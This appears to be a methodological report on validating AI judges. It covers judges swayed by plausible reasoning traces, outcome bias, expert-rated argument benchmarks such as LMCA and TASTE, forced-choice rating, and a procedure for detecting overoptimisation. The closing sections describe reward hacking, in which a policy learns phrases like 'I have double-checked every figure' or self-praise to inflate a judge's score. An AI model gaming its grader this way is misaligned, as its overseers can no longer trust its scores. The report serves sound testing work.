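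The table gives the share of wrong answers that five of the judges each accepted on one of the factual sets. Tu and colleagues report accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers, so the figures here are theirs divided by the share of answers that were wrong. The first two columns cover answers by a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the last two cover answers by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning |
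|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The two weak judges, at the top, accepted more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning. The three strong judges accepted fewer or about the same number when Qwen3-8B had written the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had written it, every judge accepted far more wrong answers, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong.

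Some of the successes are also weaker than they look. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see Qwen3-8B's reasoning, it agreed with the answer key on 84% of answers, up from 76%. But it rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%, and Youden's J fell from 62 points to 48. Claude had mainly become stricter, which helps accuracy when 77% of the answers are wrong. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge, however, J rose from 46 to 52.

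On easy maths problems, Qwen3-8B agreed with the answer key more often when it could read reasoning written by the same model, but it caught fewer wrong answers. Agreement rose from 75% to 95% because the judge accepted 99% of all answers, and 94% of them were correct. Of the 30 wrong answers, it accepted 26, up from 12 without the reasoning.

A wrong chain of reasoning can be persuasive because the steps after the first mistake are consistent with each other. When asked about the girl in the video for a Green Day song, Qwen3-8B put the song on the wrong album, then named a fan who had supposedly been at the shoot. A judge that lacks the correct answer can find little to object to in such a chain.

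Tu and colleagues then tried to isolate fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. With the statements at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. In this test 45% of the answers were correct, so DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all the correct ones, although the answers had not changed. Statements at the end affected most judges less, and GPT-4o still accepted 39%.

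The study shows that access to reasoning can make a judge worse at spotting wrong answers, and that the effect depends on the source of the reasoning. A tester can check for this by running the judge with and without the reasoning and comparing J, using traces from the strongest policy available. The study doesn't isolate the effect of style, however. Adding irrelevant facts also changes a trace's content and length, and a reader might reasonably distrust a trace that includes an irrelevant fact about the Earth's orbit. In the main comparison, adding a chain adds both arguments and prose. The judges also had to answer at once, without working through the problem first, and they were asked to assess the answer, not the reasoning.

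### Good decisions with bad results

A judge can also ignore logical errors in the steps and look only at whether the final result is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls this "fallacy oversight". The shortcut has some basis in mathematics, where a wrong answer proves that there is a mistake somewhere. But a sound decision under uncertainty can turn out badly by chance.

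People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, defined outcome bias as taking the outcome into account in ways that are irrelevant to the quality of the decision. To measure it, they gave students everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, so that the outcome added no information relevant to the decision's quality. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died.

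That experiment had only 20 students, and some may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. A later experiment addressed this suspicion with a gamble in which a man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. When he gambled, students rated his decision 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The gap was larger, with ratings of 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 people who said outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), so knowing the principle evidently does not protect people from the bias.

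The bridge gives all four combinations of sound or unsound decision and good or bad result. The figures include the cost of the measure.

| Decision | Bridge stands | Bridge collapses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: set a weight limit | 99.5% chance, costs 1 million | 0.5% chance, costs 201 million | 2 million |
| Unsound: do nothing, after misreading 2% as 0.2% | 98% chance, costs nothing | 2% chance, costs 200 million | 4 million |

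The unsound decision has the best result in the table and usually turns out better than the sound decision, which has the worst result.

Assuming any load that would bring down the bridge with a limit in place would also bring it down without one, doing nothing turns out worse only when a limit would have saved the bridge, which happens 1.5% of the time. In the other 98.5% of cases, a judge that went by results would prefer the misreading trace.

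### Hiding the result

The simplest way to keep outcomes from influencing the judge is to end the trace at the recommendation, before anything has happened. For agents that act many times, the judge can assess each step using only the information the agent had at that point. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgments on agents' work, follows this rule. Its judge sees neither the later steps nor its own verdicts on earlier ones, but it does see the earlier results that the agent had seen, which it needs to tell whether the agent should have changed course.

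To measure the bias, the tester makes three copies of each trace. One stops at the decision, one adds a good result and one adds a bad result. The decision should get the same score in all three. The copy without a result shows whether a good result raises the score or a bad one lowers it. The studies of people could not separate these effects because every participant learned an outcome. The tester should make these copies for both sound and unsound decisions, since a judge might score a sound decision correctly after a bad result but still overrate an unsound one after a good result.

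A developer might show the judge the result and instruct it to ignore it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier work distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from preventing access to it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) provides some recent evidence on how well the instruction works. The study tested 11 models on a simple choice between a reliable tool and a less reliable one. A scripted agent had used one of the tools and had either succeeded or failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with a log of several hundred earlier runs, and chose a tool for the next run.

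After the reliable tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Adding an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. The instruction cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate from 12.5% to 0%, but Mistral Large 4's rate was 16.9% without it and 18.4% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a sound decision, with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect on the models as a group.

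These models were writing lessons and choosing tools, which is a different task from scoring a trace. Part of the effect may also have been reasonable caution. The effect was more than four times as large when the log did not state that failures were independent, so that a recent failure could mean the tool was broken. Still, if an instruction leaves most of the effect in place, hiding the result is safer where possible.

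The opposite mistake is to show the judge only the result. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted single faults in records of a simulated customer-support agent. In some records, the agent refunded the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible, so a bad process led to a good outcome. The customer received the same reply as in the version without the fault.

A small model, Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the final reply. On the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty records and flagged the sound versions of the same records exactly as often, so it had detected none of these faults. When the same model read every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 sound records.

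The model's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. When it could read every step but had to judge only the reply, the difference between its flag rates on faulty and sound records was 69 percentage points instead of 100. When it was checking steps, it caught only 9 of 50 replies containing a promise the agent had invented. These faults were simple and the sound records followed a fixed script, so real work would be harder to judge.

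### What outcomes show over many cases

One objection to ignoring results is that they contain information about quality. Good decisions are good because they tend to turn out better, and a judge that always ignored results could keep approving a decision method that repeatedly fails.

Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence in two cases. If we don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that they overlooked or ignored a risk. And in a series of similar decisions, earlier results help to estimate the probabilities for later ones. A judge with a full trace needs the first kind of evidence less, although a trace can leave out or misreport what the policy knew.

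For the second kind, the number of cases is critical. Suppose that n towns set a weight limit and another n do nothing, and that the bridges are independent. The variance of one town's cost is 200² × p × (1 − p), where p is its risk of collapse. This comes to 784 for doing nothing and 199 for the limit, with costs in millions. The standard error of the difference between the two average costs is therefore

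√((784 + 199) ÷ n)

The true difference is 2 million. With 100 towns in each group, the standard error is 3.1 million, so the results would be very weak evidence of which decision was better. About 1,000 towns in each group would bring the standard error down to 1 million, half the true difference. With that many towns, we would expect 20 collapses in one group and 5 in the other.

Outcomes are therefore useful for checking a judge over many decisions, but they are nearly useless for scoring a single trace like this one. The tester can hide the results while the judge scores the traces, so that the judge cannot copy them, and then check whether the decisions with higher scores turned out better on average. This check needs fewer cases when good and bad decisions lead to very different results, as they do for many everyday tasks, and the most cases when the bad outcome is a rare disaster.

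### Discussion that follows the rules

A discussion can be polite, give reasons and respond to objections without changing anyone's thinking. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, published in August 2026, Flechtner looked for this problem in groups of five AI agents. The groups discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people who meet to discuss a public question. The study used 1,980 runs with models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A third of the runs had no discussion, for comparison.

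The AI groups averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, almost the same as the 2.98 averaged by people at a European deliberative event. The index is a procedural measure that scores features such as justification and respect.

The other main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, tests whether people who share reasons also share preferences to the same degree. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks a list of policies. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are:

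DRI = 1 − 2 × average over pairs of |correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings|

Two people who disagree about both the considerations and the policies, with a correlation of −0.5 on each, score a perfect 1 because their different preferences match their different reasons. Two people with correlations of 0.8 on the considerations and 0.2 on the policies score −0.2, because they see the considerations in much the same way but rank the policies quite differently.

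Discussion raised the index by 0.029 in AI groups that had instructions on how to deliberate well, and by 0.099 in the human assemblies. The AI groups' index rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on contested questions such as Swiss health care reform. The AI agents' views were about a third as diverse as the humans' at the start. People's views converged as they talked, while the agents' views diverged slightly. In a small pilot, giving the agents contrasting viewpoints made their views more diverse than the humans' but did not improve the index.

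The averages make the difference in gains look more certain than it is. The 95% intervals overlap, running from −0.004 to 0.076 for the AI groups and from 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The human discussions behind the procedural scores also came from a different event than the assemblies. The index only measures whether answers to a survey fit together, so a group could raise it without weighing anyone's arguments. The gap in diversity is much larger and does not depend on the index. Flechtner describes transcripts in which agents acknowledge one another and build on shared positions but rarely defend incompatible ones.

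A judge whose rubric rewards justification, respect and mention of counterarguments could give such a discussion full marks. The tester can check for this by adapting the pair of bridge traces in which a second inspection makes closure the cheapest option. In the damaged copy, the reasoner still keeps the weight limit, but now thanks the inspector, restates the finding accurately and calls it a serious concern. In the sound trace, which is the same length but more bluntly written, the reasoner switches to closure. The judge should score the sound trace higher, because the objection changes the decision only in that trace.

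## Checking a judge against experts where there is no answer key

The bridge decision had a right answer because the town had put a price on everything. Suppose instead that a collapse would probably kill people, and the town must decide whether it may accept a 0.5% risk of one to avoid the cost of closing the bridge. People who agree on every figure can still disagree about this. Many questions in ethics, philosophy and strategy are similar, so a tester checking a judge on them usually has to rely on experts.

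Experts can rate finished arguments or write the criteria that good reasoning should meet. Either way, they will sometimes disagree with one another, which limits how closely even an excellent judge can match them.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that people can agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on its conclusion. For example, nobody has settled whether utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being, is true. But its supporters and critics can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant to a version that explicitly assumes finite amounts.

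Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique of it. The positions come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half the critiques. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the expert assesses |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
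| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique argues |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The rubric defines centrality and strength quite exactly. Suppose a position argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so the chance of Z is 75%. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall to 50%, a third lower, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, and the overall rating starts from that product.

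Experts often can't tell how to divide the credit between the two factors. A critique showing that a voting system fails an unimportant test could be rated as a weak attack on the whole system or a strong attack on a minor point. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of the two ratings.

In one position, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from two purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts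 gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

### Turning ratings into a score for the judge

Cooper and colleagues use two measures of error. The ranking loss compares two critiques of the same position. It is 0 if the judge puts them in the same order as the expert, and otherwise depends on the gap between the expert's ratings:

- **Wrong order:** the loss is the whole gap.
- **Tie:** the loss is half the gap.

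Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 therefore gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert might reverse them on another day. The researchers average the loss over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

On 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest loss of the models tested, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. A random judge loses half the average gap, so the average gap, which is the most a judge could lose, must have been about 0.35. GPT-5's loss was about 23% of that maximum.

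The pointwise loss compares the ratings themselves:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term stands for the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the expert's. If the expert rated the clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably rate its other qualities. Opus 4 rated the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs 0.9 too high overall, 0.9 too high on the product and 1 too high on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242.

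Average squared error, a familiar measure, rewards a weak judge for giving everything a middling score. Only a few of the leading models had a lower squared error than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average overall rating, a little over 0.3.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and switching on extended reasoning made little difference to them. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss went from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's went from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and coding, and that the training didn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

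### How much the experts agree

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and other researchers rated some of the same ones independently. The table compares their ratings, and GPT-5's, with Cooper's first ratings. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Second rater | Shared critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
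| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but far from identical. To find out why, four to six people rated a random set of 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only for a reason related to the argument, not because others disagreed.

Before the discussion, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After she rechecked them, still without seeing the others' ratings, the difference fell to 0.077. Much of the initial disagreement therefore came from slips that a second reading could fix. After the discussion, each rater differed from the average by 0.058 to 0.069. These last differences are slightly understated because each rater's final ratings are part of the average.

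Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Three disagreements were still large at the end. One was over a critique of the claim that only interference by other people can limit someone's freedom. The critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree to walk. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

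### The ceiling

When experts disagree, a judge that perfectly detects quality will still not match their ratings perfectly. Suppose each rating is the true quality of the critique plus a random error, and that two experts make independent errors of the same typical size. Then the highest correlation that a perfect judge can expect with one expert's ratings is

ceiling = √(correlation between the two experts)

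If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.72, the ceiling on a judge's correlation with either expert is about 0.85. Averaging the two experts' ratings cancels some of their error and raises the ceiling to about 0.92. A tester who wants to distinguish between two very good judges therefore needs more raters for each item.

The dataset has grown since it was first described. The text dated September 2025 lists 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. In August 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) listed 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The larger version is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation.

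Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports LMCA results as the correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is 85. These scores can't be compared with the losses above, which were calculated with different formulas on the smaller dataset.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Two other tests make up 20% each:

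- **DTBench** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly on situations where someone can predict a model's behaviour or where the model interacts with copies of itself. These questions do have answer keys.
- **ACCoRD** checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The index uses 567 such constraints, all checked by people.

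The index's ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the highest score was 73.6 ± 2.1, from Claude Opus 5. Its LMCA score was at least about 56, which is what it would have been if Opus 5 had scored 100 on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores are still well below that test's ceiling of 85, and loosely estimate that models will begin to reach it around August 2027. DTBench is already nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly.

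ACCoRD is interesting for testers because they can check consistency without an expert's opinion on the question itself. A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, but a perfectly consistent judge could still give high scores to terrible arguments.

### What an agreement score leaves untested

A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 with experts is weaker evidence that a judge can assess arguments than it sounds, because a judge could achieve some of that correlation without reading the arguments closely. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. The experts didn't see who had written each critique, but they could often guess. A judge that simply gave lower scores to critiques in a language model's style would therefore agree with the experts more often than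 chance.

The tester can rewrite strong and weak critiques in the same style and check whether the judge still separates them. The ranking loss helps a little because it compares critiques of the same position, which removes differences between topics. It doesn't remove differences between authors, and many positions have only one critique or only bad ones, so they provide few useful comparisons.

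As with the stages of deliberation, a judge with a good average can still miss one kind of fault, but the seven ratings make this easier to check. For example, a tester could pick out the critiques that experts rated high on correctness but low on centrality, and see whether the judge treats true but irrelevant objections as serious.

Finally, the score mostly measures agreement with one person. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version, and most have no second rating. She also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges, looking at their ratings as she did so. That probably corrected some mistakes, but it may also have made the labels slightly more favourable to models, because it gave her no reason to revisit ratings where she and the models were wrong in the same way.

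### Criteria written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria, written in advance, that state what experts think the reasoning should include or avoid. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, so the experts don't have to read every new trace. A separate set of 150 cases tests whether a model can reason within each of five major schools of ethics. No one has to decide which school is right, because a trace can apply Kant's ethics well or badly whether or not Kant was correct.

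The criteria for the bridge case might require the reasoning to mention that drivers have not agreed to the risk and that the town could warn them. But suppose nobody thought of the residents who would take much longer to reach a hospital if the bridge closed. A trace that raised this point would get no credit for it, and could score lower than one that used the space to cover the listed points.

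To estimate how much a list leaves out, the tester could ask a second group of experts to write criteria for the same scenario without seeing the first list. Suppose each group writes 20 criteria and 12 appear on both lists. The second group has found 60% of the first group's criteria. If it found the same share of all the relevant criteria, there would be about 20 ÷ 0.6 = 33 in total, and each list would be missing about 13. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will think of the obvious criteria and may miss the obscure ones. Experts with a similar education will also overlap more, which makes their lists look more complete than they are.

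### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

Strategic judgement is harder still to rate, because the quality of a plan depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

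Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, little more than chance. Agreement rose to 77%, mostly because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher reported strong confidence in both scores after a discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They compared these choices with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in that discussion.

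| Judgements included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement. It seems to have helped only where the researchers were confident. Agreement there rose from 59% to 68%, but this is based on only about 70 comparisons at each stage. The two-point minimum then raised agreement by another 15 percentage points.

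This selection is reasonable, because a label that other experts would reject half the time is useless for testing a judge. But it limits the test to the clearer cases. The researchers' preferences provide no usable standard for the rest, so nobody can tell whether a judge's choices there are good.

The 77% is the score of a typical researcher, and a perfect judge should do better. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it with probability a, independently. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

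agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% means that a is about 87%, so a judge that was always right would match the labels 87% of the time. With the original agreement of 53%, even a perfect judge would have matched only 62% of the labels and would have been hard to tell from one that guessed.

### How bad are the models?

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is at the top of that range. It was the best of 19 models, and the other 18 all scored within two standard deviations of chance, the lowest at about 41%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach about 60% between a third and a half of the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

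The models also seem to have applied a different standard from the researchers. The rubric told everyone not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. The models' explanations suggest that they still chose on this basis 42% of the time when both proposals were written for the same question, and 5% of the time when the questions were different. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

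*TASTE* reports that Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about 23% of the other 18 pairs right. A model that can't tell the proposals apart should get about half right, so Fable 5 was probably choosing by a criterion the researchers had rejected. A better prompt might fix much of that.

The comparison with people is also uneven. A reader of *TASTE* pointed out online that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. The reply conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is very little for a plan that would take months to carry out.

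### Making raters choose one answer

How experts record their opinions also affects which judge looks best. Many tests make each rater pick a single verdict, even when the criterion allows more than one. The coders of parliamentary speeches had this problem with counterarguments.

Suppose experts mark 100 traces as "answers the objection" or "does not". The verdict is clear for 60 traces, and either verdict is reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose, the experts mark all 40 as "answers the objection". Judge A is equally lenient on those 40 but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B gets only 2 clear cases wrong, but it is stricter and marks 30 of the borderline traces as "does not".

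| Judge | Clear cases right | Borderline cases matching the forced choice | Agreement when experts choose one | Agreement when experts may accept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 58 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 68% | 98% |

The forced choice makes A look far better, although B is more accurate on items with a correct answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found across 11 rating tasks that validation with forced choices sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected when raters could mark every verdict they considered reasonable.

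Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide disagreement between experts. If most experts lean towards leniency on the borderline cases, the majority verdict will be lenient on nearly all of them. Allowing several answers also has a drawback, since a rater who is unsure or in a hurry can mark every verdict as acceptable. The tester should therefore ask raters who accept both verdicts to explain why each is reasonable, and report the judge's results on the clear cases separately.

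If the score will be used with a strict cut-off, borderline cases still have to pass or fail, so the developer needs to decide how lenient the judge should be and write that into the rubric.

### Quality or one group's taste?

The case for expert ratings is that the alternatives are usually worse. Non-experts may reward persuasive writing, and waiting for results can take years or provide very little evidence about a single decision. The experts' disagreements also aren't all matters of taste. A language model sorted the causes of disagreement in the *TASTE* discussions, and 37% came from misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about the role of the question, or ignorance of earlier work. More time or better information could fix most of those. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, which experiments could eventually settle. Only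 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease of execution. (The rest had other causes.)

The conceptual arguments also provide some support. In the discussions of the 52 critiques, raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. This is what we would expect if people can rate an argument without simply rewarding their own side.

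Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right. The ceiling formula treats disagreement as random error, but a false belief that all the experts share produces no disagreement. It would raise the ceiling, and a judge that had learned it would outscore one that had rejected it. This is a concern for both datasets. The researchers who rated the conceptual arguments mostly built the dataset themselves, and the ten raters for *TASTE* came from one research centre and one fellowship programme.

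*IdeaTaste* (2026) examined whether ideas outside a community's taste are missed opportunities or just weaker. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using the literature up to 2025, and the researchers compared them with papers people in the same fields published in 2026. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, and the AI proposals were furthest behind on expected success. This suggests that the unusual ideas were mostly worse. But reviewers from a field may share its blind spots, so the study can't rule out that a few of the low-scoring ideas were excellent.

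The tester can measure the problem directly by asking two groups with different training, such as economists and moral philosophers for the bridge, to rate the same traces. If ratings correlate at 0.7 within each group but only 0.4 between them, much of the agreement within a group comes from its own outlook. A judge that correlates at 0.8 with the economists and 0.4 with the philosophers has mostly learned to rate traces as economists do. This check matters more if a developer trains the judge on expert ratings, because the judge will also learn the group's taste.

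How much a tester can trust expert ratings therefore depends on the kind of fault. Economists and philosophers should both mark down an argument that contradicts itself, relies on an invented fact or attacks a claim nobody made, so a judge that misses these faults fails by either group's standard. But the two groups may never agree on how much money justifies a 0.5% risk of deaths. On that question, the tester can check whether the judge gives similar scores to equally careful arguments for closing the bridge and for keeping it open.

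## Setting up a test in which a model optimises the judge's score

A judge can pass every test described so far and still be a poor training reward. Those tests use a fixed set of traces, so they reveal only the faults that somebody planted or happened to collect. A policy in training keeps writing new traces, and the training reinforces those that score highest, including any that the judge overrates.

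Suppose a judge of bridge advice adds a point whenever a trace ends with "I have double-checked every figure". If no test trace contains that sentence, the judge can still order every matched pair correctly. But if a policy ends one trace in a thousand with it, those traces will score higher, and reinforcement learning will make the sentence more common. The policy needs no information about the judge, because random variation and repeated selection are enough to find the weakness.

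This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers call the effect overoptimisation or reward hacking.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the judge, including its model version, prompt, rubric and settings.
2. Choose a reference measure, such as an answer key or a stronger panel, that the policy never sees.
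3. Let the policy raise its score from the judge on one set of questions.
4. At regular intervals, have the policy answer a separate set of questions, and score the same answers with both the judge and the reference.
5. Plot the two scores as the optimisation proceeds.

Testers also have to avoid using the reference to make decisions about the training. If they use it to pick the learning rate or the best saved version of the policy, they are selecting for high reference scores and need new questions or another measure for the final check.

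Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used this design for medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 training steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions that were not in the training data. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for training, which needed scores for 16 answers to each question.

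If the two curves diverge, the tester still has to show that the judge caused the gap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but used the answer key as the reward. If the gap appears only when the judge supplies the reward, the training method is unlikely to be the cause.

The tester can also check that the procedure would detect a problem if there were one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge's score by giving a bonus for a chosen feature such as self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could measure how far the policy exploited it. In two of eight settings the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature. If a test finds no exploitation,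 the training may therefore just have been too short.

One run is also too few, because whether the gap widens can depend on the random seed. With one of Zhou's policies, it widened in three of five otherwise identical runs.

### How much pressure to apply

The mildest form of optimisation is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to each question and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. The policy doesn't change, so the search covers only answers that it already writes reasonably often. The test takes little compute, and a tester who has scored 64 answers per question can calculate the expected result for every smaller N without sampling again. But the optimisation pressure grows slowly with N. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 8,192 only about 3.8.

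Revising prompts usually goes further. After each round, a model reads the scores and the judge's comments and rewrites the policy's instructions. The tester keeps the changes that raise the score. Each round builds on the last, so the policy can end up writing traces it would almost never have produced under the original instructions.

Reinforcement learning updates the policy, often hundreds of times, and a shortcut learned on one question can carry over to others. Yang and colleagues point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many rubrics. A policy could satisfy such a criterion wherever it appears by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contained.

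This order is only a rough guide, since choosing the best of thousands of answers may apply more pressure than a few training steps. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy's outputs had moved from where they started with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-N selection is

KL = ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N

Best-of-N selection with N = 64 gives a KL divergence of about 3.2. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so plotting the reference score against the judge's score is a better way to compare methods.

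Tied scores also reduce the optimisation pressure, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the tied pairs. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. When nearly all the answers tie, the policy has little to learn from, so flat curves are poor evidence that the judge is robust.

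### Quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the score that consistently depends on something other than quality, such as length or self-praise. Noise is the part that changes when the judge scores the same answer again. Reward hacking means that average bias rises while average quality stays the same or falls.

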